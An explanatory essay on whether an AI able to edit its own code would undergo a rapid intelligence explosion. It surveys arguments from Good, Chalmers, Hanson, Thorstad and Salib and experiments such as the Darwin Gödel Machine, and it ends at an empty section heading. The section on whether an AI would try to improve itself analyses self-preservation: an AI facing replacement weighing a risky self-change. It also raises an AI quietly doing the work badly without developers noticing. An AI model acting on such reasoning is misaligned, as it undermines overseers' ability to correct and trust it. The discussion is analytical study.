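# Would an AI that can edit its own code undergo a rapid intelligence explosion?

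## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves at an accelerating pace because each gain in its ability speeds up the next. The idea is about seventy years old, and people have long paired it with the strong claim that once an AI can change its own workings and is put to use, a runaway rise in its intelligence is close to certain. AI companies now give AI systems a growing share of the work of building AI, so the claim has become a practical question as well as a philosophical one.

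Put exactly, the claim is a conditional probability:

P(fast takeoff | self-modification and deployment) ≈ 1

The vertical bar means "given". Self-modification is when an AI system changes any part of itself. Deployment is when the system is used, either inside the company that made it (internal deployment) or by customers and the public (external deployment). A fast takeoff is when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far superhuman ability in about a year or less.

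A person could accept this claim and still expect no takeoff, for instance because they expect governments to ban self-modifying systems. A person who thinks a fast takeoff is fairly likely could also reject the claim, because they think self-modification and deployment by themselves do little to determine whether one happens.

### From Good's argument to the seed AI

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good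 argued, such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's argument has two steps. The first is that a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. The second is that the process repeats, so one system builds a second, which builds a third, and each is better at building than the last. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this second step unstated. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why it would follow. If people designed the first machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design one more intelligent than any that people can design, and therefore one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor. But Chalmers adds the condition that each machine actually does what it is capable of, and later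 critics have found further gaps in the reasoning behind Good's word "unquestionably".

In his passage, Good described machines designing later machines, which doesn't require any machine to edit itself. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural circuit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that improvement in present-day AI development can come from a mixture of AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computing infrastructure, with no single program rewriting its own code.

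The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is largely responsible for the shift from Good's claim about machines as designers to a claim about one program working on itself. In his email *Re: seed AI* (1999), Yudkowsky claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses the idea more fully, and its default scenario is a single seed AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. *Seed AI*, a later community definition on the forum LessWrong, adds that the rewriting happens without human intervention.

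### What an AI's "own code" is

Around 2000 it was natural to picture an AI as a program that people write line by line. Yudkowsky's example of an early attempt at a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko worked by rules of thumb written in LISP code, and some of the rules spliced and altered other rules. When an altered rule crashed, Eurisko discarded it and kept running. In a program like this, changing the code changes what the program can do.

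Modern AI systems are neural networks, and their abilities are stored in learned numbers rather than in the text of their code. The smallest possible network might estimate the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by a number w, currently 3,000 dollars per square metre. Its code is a single line: price equals w times area. A separate training program compares the network's estimates with the real prices of past sales and adjusts w to reduce the error. If flats of 100 square metres sell for 330,000 dollars, training moves w from 3,000 towards 3,300. Everything the network has learned about the market is stored in w, so tidying the line of code would not add to that knowledge.

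Numbers of this kind are called weights. A large language model, the type of network behind systems such as Anthropic's Claude, has billions of them. Anybody can see what an edit does when there is only one weight, but people can rarely find which of billions are behind a particular failing and correct them by hand, so they usually improve these models with more training.

Besits weights, an AI system has a training pipeline and a scaffold. The training pipeline is the code and data that produce the weights. In the flat-price example, these are the program that adjusts w and the record of past sales. The scaffold, which some authors call the harness, is the ordinary program around the finished network. For the flat prices, it might fetch the floor area from an advertisement and print the estimate. For a language model, it supplies instructions, tools, memory and rules about when to stop,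 and turns the bare model into an "agent" that can work through a task in many steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, observe that an agent can inspect and edit its own scaffold, and they call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

An AI tasked with improving itself can make several different kinds of changes. It can add an instruction to its scaffold, such as "check each sum twice", which takes effect immediately and which a person can read. It can start a training run that alters its weights. Or it can rewrite the training pipeline, which improves the next version but leaves the current one unchanged. All three count as self-modification in the broad sense, but the last is closest to what Good had in mind.

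Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes a small case of this last kind. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude is editing a training pipeline in this test, but the pipeline is a miniature one for a different network, and Claude's own weights don't change.

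It matters which parts of itself the AI can change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that changing the scaffold around fixed weights plausibly hits a ceiling: the best result those weights could produce with any scaffold the model can build. Unlimited improvement would then require changes to the weights or the network's architecture. The paper assumes this ceiling in its model and does not measure it, but the argument is a reason to specify which parts a "self-rewriting" AI can rewrite.

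A program can alter its own code without getting better at anything, as polymorphic computer viruses do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that has such self-modification as its lowest level. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong recursive self-improvement raises the system's ability to improve itself. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current self-improving language models at the weak level, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

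### Four things that go under one name

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) usually refers to a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. Authors differ on how much of the work the AI must do. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI has not reached this point and will not inevitably do so. Ord uses the term even when humans do almost all the work and when the gains soon taper off.

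Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, draw a different distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed outside test, such as a set of programming problems with known answers. Open-ended RSI also changes the test or the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind, so a headline about "self-improving AI" usually describes something much more limited than Good's intelligence explosion.

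In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found the usage so inconsistent that they based their analysis on narrower terms. They distinguish between a feedback loop, automated research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion.

A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. This condition is so weak that most technologies arguably meet it, and AI has met it for a long time. In the 2008 exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson described such loops among ordinary tools, where some tools help improve others in cycles that lead back to the first. He wrote that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

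Automated research is a stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least as good as those human researchers make at the same cost. A company in that position might still employ people because of regulation or because its habits are slow to change. It might also see no acceleration, since replacing every researcher with an equally good and equally expensive AI would leave the pace of progress unchanged.

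Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress in AI speeds up without growth in outside inputs, chiefly human labour and computing power ("compute"). Suppose a company holds its staff and compute fixed and measures algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a given level of ability requires. If efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in ten, then in eight, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the doublings take twelve months, then fifteen, then twenty, the feedback loop exists but is weakening, even if AI does all the research. Most real companies hold neither staff nor compute fixed, so it is hard to tell whether AI is improving faster because the loop is strong or because they have bought more chips.

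For Cunningham and colleagues, finally, an intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. That sounds absurd until one sees how it arises. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky that concerns computing speed. Speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, then three, because faster machines do the design work faster. The intervals add up to four years, and infinitely many doublings fit inside them. (Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and keeps it separate from an intelligence explosion, since a machine could become faster without becoming any cleverer.)

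Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Something would stop the process first, and the model is useful only until then. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential and still not reach infinity at any finite date, so the strict definition excludes some extremely fast growth. Most writers outside economics use the looser sense, in which ability keeps accelerating because each gain speeds up the next. The claim about self-modifying AI is strong even in that sense.

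### How fast is "fast"?

Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary defines a "hard takeoff" as an AI's rise from human-equivalent or lower intelligence to superintelligence in days or hours. A table in the same work gives "weeks or hours" and calls a rise that takes months or years a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. His debate with Hanson popularized the nickname "foom" for the same kind of event, in which generally intelligent AIs improve their own capabilities very quickly, but the term has no fixed timescale.

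Chalmers was less strict about timing. His argument in *The Singularity* goes from AI at the level of an average human to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and then to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step comes "soon after" the one before, by which he meant within decades. He thought "within years" was not unreasonable, and noted that some would say days for the step to AI++.

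These differences are large enough that people who expect the same events can appear to disagree. A rise from human level to AI++ over eight months would be a slow takeoff by Yudkowsky's 2001 table and a fast one by the standard of about a year. The starting and ending points matter as much as the duration, since a forecast that starts from a below-human program covers a much larger increase in ability than one that starts from AI+.

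Speed is also separate from self-sustaining acceleration. If doubling times shrank from ten years to nine and then to eight while outside inputs stayed fixed, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but this would not be a fast takeoff. A burst of growth that later died out could still carry AI from human level to far beyond it within a year. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such bursts because the strength of the feedback loop can change as AI improves.

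### What else has to be true

Self-modification and deployment leave many questions open. Chalmers addressed some of them by adding "absent defeaters" to every premise of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He treated a shortage of resources as a borderline case, since a machine that lacks the means to build its successor may not have the capacity at all.

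Six further conditions must hold for an AI's changes to itself to cause a fast takeoff. A takeoff by this route can be no more probable than the least probable condition, so the claim that it is nearly certain is true only if every condition is nearly certain once self-modification and deployment are in place.

- Attempt: the AI, or the people who run it, must actually set it to work on improving AI. A deployed system may spend all its time answering customers' questions.
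- Competence: its changes must make the system better, on a test that tracks real ability, and must go on doing so after the easy corrections are gone.
- Access: it must be able to reach the parts that matter, which may mean the weights and the training pipeline and not only the scaffold.
- Permission: developers, and anyone else with the power to stop the process, must let it run.
- Compounding: each gain must help produce the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the rounds must follow one another quickly enough to fit the whole rise into about a year.
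- Resources: there must be enough compute and data for the experiments and training runs that each round requires.

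## Does an explosion follow from the ability to self-modify?

The best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion combine self-editing with further premises about how people make AI and how much a designer's skill improves with intelligence. Most of the dispute is over those further premises.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers set out the most careful version. It runs from human-level AI to AI++, his name for AI far beyond any human. Condensed, it has five premises:

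1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method, which is one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. Extending the method produces an AI more intelligent than any human.
3. A system that is significantly more intelligent than its maker can design a system significantly more intelligent than any its maker could design.
4. Each system in the series does what it is capable of.
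5. Enough steps of this kind lead to AI++.

If all five are true, human-level AI leads to AI++. None of them mentions a machine that edits itself.

Some ways of making a human-level mind are not extendible. Chalmers gives the example of biological reproduction, since getting better at it would not produce smarter children. Copying a brain into a computer is also limited, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading systems are built with machine learning, so premise 1 looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

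The argument depends mostly on premise 3. It assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting value after 49 generations. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to a 2.5% gain, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting value, even though the series never ends and every system is more intelligent than its maker.

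Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis, but finds the thesis plausible anyway. As evidence, he suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who designs nothing of importance. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

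The premises do not fix how long a generation takes. The argument works equally well whether 49 generations take just under a year, at one a week, or about half a century, at one a year. A reader can therefore accept all five premises without expecting a fast takeoff. Chalmers argues for speed separately, on the assumption that AI beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

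The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs some ability, such as programming, for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming skill would then explode, and whatever reliably rises with it would rise too. Skill at science or diplomacy may not rise with programming skill, and Chalmers lists a weak connection between such abilities among the ways an explosion could fail to matter.

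### Loosemore and Goertzel on bottlenecks

The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) were more confident in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, but they started from a more capable machine. Their one prerequisite is an AI that understands its own design and can think imaginatively about improving it, so an AI that could only do household chores would not qualify. In their account, the explosion starts when a well-qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory" (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence). Such an AI already has the skill, the assignment and an employer who wants it to succeed. They call an explosion probable given all of these conditions, which require much more than the ability to rewrite code.

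They were also willing to call a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human level an explosion of sorts even if it took a century. The first such AI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed an expensive and unusual supercomputer whose owners moved slowly, or two months if it ran on ordinary hardware with open-source software. They warned that the factors interact in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

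Much of Loosemore and Goertzel's case responds to a list of possible bottlenecks by the futurist Anders Sandberg. On money, they argue that governments and companies would spend whatever it took once they saw a working prototype, as the United States did on the Apollo programme. The need for experiments is harder to dismiss, because an AI designing faster chips has to test ways of making them, and some tests take a fixed time however many run side by side. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that nobody can tell in advance which experiments have to be slow, since a cleverer experimenter might find a quick test that answers the same question as waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

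Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, works out what happens if they are wrong about this. In Luuk's model, an agent chooses hypotheses to test from a pool in which a fraction *r* would be productive. With probability β the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. A smarter agent has a higher β. The chance that a given test is productive is

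β + (1 − β)*r*

If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds on 91% of tests and an agent with β = 0.1 on 19%, so the smarter agent is about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage grows towards a limit of 9, the ratio of the two βs. The time per test matters at least as much. In simulations where each test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

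Luuk assumes that intelligence affects which test an agent picks but not how long the test takes, which Loosemore and Goertzel doubt. Luuk also acknowledges that the model offers much less protection against a rapid explosion when the work is purely digital. Much AI research is digital, although training a large model is also a slow experiment.

### Hanson's toolmakers

Hanson opened his debate with Yudkowsky by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists hearing a pitch from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use them to make better tools, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

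The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. But Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

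Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He gave most weight to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and to cumulative advantage, the degree to which past wins help produce the next. He believed these explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson was unsure what recursivity meant, and saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

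Engelbart's team built tools that helped it build better tools, and no explosion followed. This is weaker evidence about AI, because the mouse and the hypertext editor didn't make their users much more intelligent. When AI does the research, improving the AI also improves the researchers. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to answer, since it applies to researchers of any kind. Perhaps an AI could supply the large community itself by running as many copies as its hardware allows.

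In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which defends the explosion hypothesis, one commenter objected that AI copies are clones, whereas every human researcher brings different training and ideas. Five instances of ChatGPT, the commenter said, do not produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about a machine that can duplicate Ava, a talented machine learning researcher. Her copies start with the same knowledge, but they can retrain, develop new ideas and work on different problems, while a company that hires more people instead soon runs out of people as good as Ava. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. Years earlier, a reader of a draft paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon had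 raised the same worry, suggesting that a billion Einsteins might ignore quantum physics.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the fullest attack on the premises about growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human level, but disputes that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence, and showing that nothing rules it out is not enough.

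Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing a pond without putting the fish back leaves only the deeper, warier ones. A more capable researcher would still face this difficulty. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, as chipmakers have found with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

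Thorstad's last reason is that large improvements in hardware have produced much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, researchers found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

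Whether progress looks explosive depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. In chess, Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a 400-point lead always means odds of about ten to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers made the general point that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another that is the logarithm of the first. People cannot tell from linear progress on a benchmark whether intelligence is exploding unless they agree on how much intelligence each point represents.

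Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's Turing example is more convincing. The example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that proportionality would last through dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

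Thorstad finds a similar weakness in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's formula for the speed of improvement is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement requires. Bostrom derives an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In support, he suggests that AI systems might double in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, in line with the historical trend in hardware and software. But according to the economists Thorstad cites, effort on hardware was not constant, since doubling chip capacity took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

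None of this shows that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad does not claim that it does. If ideas become harder to find, overall progress slows only if research effort grows too slowly to compensate, and in AI research each improvement could increase that effort. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another reply to the critics, similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety in a short time.

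Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude, and weaker against a burst that carries AI well past human level and then fades. They still defeat the claim of near certainty, because that claim requires a reason to expect proportionality to last, and one comparison with Turing does not provide it.

### Rewriting without improving

A program can change itself without improving. The flat-price program could repeatedly rename its single weight, w, and reorder its instructions without making its estimates any better. Most random changes to the value of w would make them worse. To improve, the program needs a way to propose useful changes and a test to distinguish them from harmful ones.

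Even well-chosen changes can stop producing improvements. The writer Ted Chiang has compared self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces very fast instructions, and use an old compiler to translate it. The new compiler will run slowly. If they then use it to translate its own code, they get a fast version. Doing this again gives them the same program, with no further speedup, because the compiler has already made every improvement it can make.

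AI researchers had seen this pattern well before language models. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many in the field had come to speak of the "bootstrap fallacy", the mistaken belief that a learning machine could improve itself without limit. Decades of attempts had stalled at disappointingly low levels. Lenat's Eurisko and its predecessor AM came closest, but they also stopped improving.

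Hall also considers people. They learn a great deal, including how to learn, but nobody has become steadily cleverer at an accelerating pace. However, people think slowly, die after several decades and cannot edit their brains, while a program has none of these handicaps. Human experience therefore cannot rule out an explosion, but these differences do not show that removing the handicaps would produce one.

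A community is a better comparison than an individual. The scientific community outlives its members, overturns its own assumptions and builds instruments that help it build better ones, and Hall sees no upper limit to what it can learn. He concludes that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a system that works like the scientific community, and that unlimited self-improvement is therefore possible. But the scientific community has improved exponentially over centuries, and self-improvement can be unlimited without producing great gains within a year.

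### Is code easier to edit than a brain?

Self-modifying AI seems plausible partly because programmers change code all the time, while brain surgery is difficult and dangerous. The researcher Max Daniel has questioned whether this contrast applies to advanced AI, though he was unsure whether anybody had ever explicitly argued that it does. Rearranging the matter on a hard disk is not obviously easier than rearranging the matter in a brain. Code seems easy to edit because today's programs are very simple compared with the minds that edit them. That simplicity let people invent programming languages, which describe a machine's workings in a form that humans can follow.

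An AI whose thinking is about as complex as its own weights would not have this advantage over itself. It might know exactly how its developers trained it and still not know which weights to change, just as a person can know a lot about education and genetics without being able to repair an adult's memory. People already have this difficulty with today's networks, whose weights they can rarely correct by hand.

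Software still has advantages over a brain that do not depend on understanding. An AI can save a copy of itself, change the copy, test it and return to the original if the change does harm. A reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft described how this might work. The AI would collect puzzles with known solutions and run slightly different versions of itself on the same puzzle from the same starting state, so that any difference in the results must come from the edit. Psychologists cannot do this with people, who remember earlier tests and may be more tired for one test than another. An AI could also adjust the settings of its training process and compare the resulting networks, without knowing why one is better.

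Trial and error can replace insight, but if each trial requires a long training run, finding an improvement is slow even though copying it is quick. The puzzles also have to measure what matters, and some abilities show up only through slow interaction with the outside world. The case for rapid self-improvement therefore depends much more on quick, trustworthy tests than on whether an AI can open its own files.

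### Explosions without self-editing

An AI doesn't need full access to its own code to improve itself. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that there are many other ways to do it. An AI could create other agents to do part of its work, or change only some of its parts. A language model that cannot change its weights might still write a program that searches the research literature better than it can, and then use that program whenever it needs to.

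It could also design a completely different system and leave itself unchanged. In both Good's argument and Chalmers's, each machine makes the next. The designer could also be a group. A company could have one AI propose experiments, another write the code and a third check the results, while people decide which ideas deserve a large training run. If every new generation made this group faster and better at AI research, the group could accelerate without any member changing itself.

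Yudkowsky, the person most closely linked with self-rewriting AI, thought fast jumps could also come from other sources. During the debate he called recursive self-improvement the biggest reason to expect a hard takeoff, but "nowhere near" the only one, since human intelligence had itself been a break with the past. He later cited the board game Go, in which programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human within about two years. Their developers improved and simplified the design, and no program rewrote its own source code.

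This limits how much a forecast can rely on self-modification. If a developer locks a model out of its own weights and scaffold but lets it design the next model from scratch, an explosion could still follow without any self-editing. Letting a customer-service model rewrite its own prompts all day, however, would bring an explosion no closer.

### Would an AI try to improve itself?

Premise 4 of Chalmers's argument is that each system will do what it is capable of, and Chalmers thought this was where the argument was most likely to fail. People might design AIs that have no inclination to create successors. AIs might also be intelligent enough to see that creating successors is not in their interests.

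Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Bostrom are the best-known sources of the opposite view. According to Human Progress's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, they argued that an AI with almost any final goal will tend to adopt certain other goals that help achieve it, including improving its own capabilities. Greater intelligence would help an AI forecast the weather or make paperclips, for example. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this reasoning to conclude that AIs that can improve themselves probably will. The argument assumes an AI that pursues goals and plans for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that whether such side-goals arise depends on the system and the constraints it works under.

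The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the picture of a goal-seeking AI but argues that such an AI would have reason not to improve itself. People worry that a highly capable AI might not share their goals, and an AI has the same reason to worry about a more capable version of itself. An AI that wants paperclips would undermine its own goal by turning itself into a more capable AI that wants postage stamps. The danger is the same whether the AI builds a separate successor or edits its own weights. It couldn't count on reversing the change because, as Salib points out, the changed AI would want to preserve its new goals. To stop in time, the original AI might need to understand its own inner workings well enough to predict the change, which is a problem researchers have not solved.

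A small calculation shows how far this fear should restrain an AI. Suppose it expects to achieve 50% of what it wants if it stays as it is, and 90% if it improves with its goals intact. If its goals change, it achieves nothing. Let *d* be the chance that they change. Improvement is the better bet if

(1 − *d*) × 0.9 > 0.5

which holds when *d* is below about 44%. An AI that already expects to achieve nearly everything it wants should refuse even a modest risk. But an AI that expects to achieve only 1%, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it, should accept a risk of almost 99%. Salib's argument offers least protection against the AIs with the most to gain from a change.

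Critics give other reasons to doubt that concern for its goals would stop an AI from improving itself. Running the same program on faster chips makes an AI more capable with little risk to its goals, and an AI might be able to prove that certain improvements to its algorithms were safe. Passing its goals on to a successor may also be easier for an AI than it is for people to give an AI theirs. A successor trained by a similar process would probably resemble the AI more closely than either resembles a human, and a simple goal is easier to pass on than the full range of human values. Competition could weaken the restraint further. If only some AIs care about preserving their goals, the others will improve first, and the careful ones may have to follow or fall behind.

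Salib's claim depends on which ability AIs develop first. He said on the Lawfare podcast that recursive self-improvement should be less dangerous than the standard story suggests, if AIs can recognize its risk before they can do it. If the abilities arrive in the opposite order, an AI could be well into the process before it had any reason to hesitate.

These arguments concern what an AI would choose for itself, but a developer can tell it to work on improving itself. Anthropic already gives each new Claude model some training code to speed up, and Claude doesn't have to want to become faster to do this. An instruction like this can start the self-improvement loop without the drive Omohundro describes. The fear Salib describes would then matter only if the AI cared about its goals, foresaw that the work might change them, and either refused or did the job badly without its developers noticing.

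## What has happened when AI systems were allowed to change themselves?

Researchers have let AI systems rewrite their scaffolds, retrain their own weights, and edit the code that trains networks or runs on chips. These experiments test whether an AI's changes make it better and whether each gain helps produce the next, which are two of the conditions for a fast takeoff. Most of the systems got better at their tasks. Few experiments checked whether a system also got better at improving itself, and those that did had mixed results.

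### Proof before change

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It would make a change only after proving mathematically that the change had higher expected utility than leaving the code alone (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). Expected utility is how well the machine would do by its own goal, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probability.

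Such proofs are very hard to find. The flat-price program would have to prove that raising its weight from 3,000 to 3,300 will improve its estimates, but whether it will depends on what buyers pay next year. An agent built around a large language model is even harder to reason about. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a seemingly useful tool that lets a coding agent run tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setting may confuse the agent in another. They concluded that, without restrictive assumptions about the system, nobody can prove in practice that such a change is beneficial.

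According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Schmidhuber's idea had no feasible version until powerful language-model agents appeared. The versions that followed don't require the proof. An agent makes a change, tries the changed version on sample tasks, and keeps it if it scores well enough. Testing can assess changes that nobody could prove anything about, but a harmful change can pass by luck.

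### Rewriting the scaffold

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues named after the theory of evolution and Schmidhuber's design. It starts with one coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold that gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. It then repeats four steps.

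1. Selection: the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. Proposal: a model reads the record of the parent's attempt at a coding task and describes one general improvement to the agent.
3. Editing: the parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
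4. Testing: the new agent tries 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents try a further 140. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original. Each task is a real problem from an open-source software project, which the agent has to solve by changing the project's code. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

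All of these gains came from changes to the scaffold, because the underlying models' weights stayed frozen. Later agents could view a few lines of a file and replace one piece of text, while the original agent had to handle whole files. The later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. One edit made the agent check whether its solution had changed anything other than test files, and try again if it had not.

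These features are sensible, but they only brought the Darwin Gödel Machine from a deliberately bare starting point to roughly the level that human engineers had already reached. OpenHands, an open-source agent that used the same version of Claude, solved 51% of the same SWE-bench tasks.

The features also helped other models. When the researchers put OpenAI's o3-mini into the best SWE-bench scaffold, it solved 33% of the tasks, compared with 23% in the original scaffold. The best Polyglot scaffold transferred less well, raising the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not the model tested during that run, by only about one percentage point.

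Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, to test whether the agents in the full system had become better at improving themselves. This version still produced better coding agents, but its gains tapered off quickly and it reached only 39% on SWE-bench. About a third of its new agents could still edit code, compared with half in the full system. This suggests that the better coders were also better at editing coding agents. However, the full system cost more than twice as much to run for the same number of rounds.

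The archive mattered even more than the self-editing. When the system always built on its latest agent and kept no others, it reached only 23%, and one bad edit could harm every later agent. In the full run, the line of agents that led to the winner dipped in score at rounds 4 and 56 and recovered both times. The researchers wrote the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and no agent could change those rules.

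*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two related systems, Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools in the middle of a job. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system chooses parents. It judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants, because the agent with the highest score may not produce the best descendants.

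### Better at the task, or better at improving?

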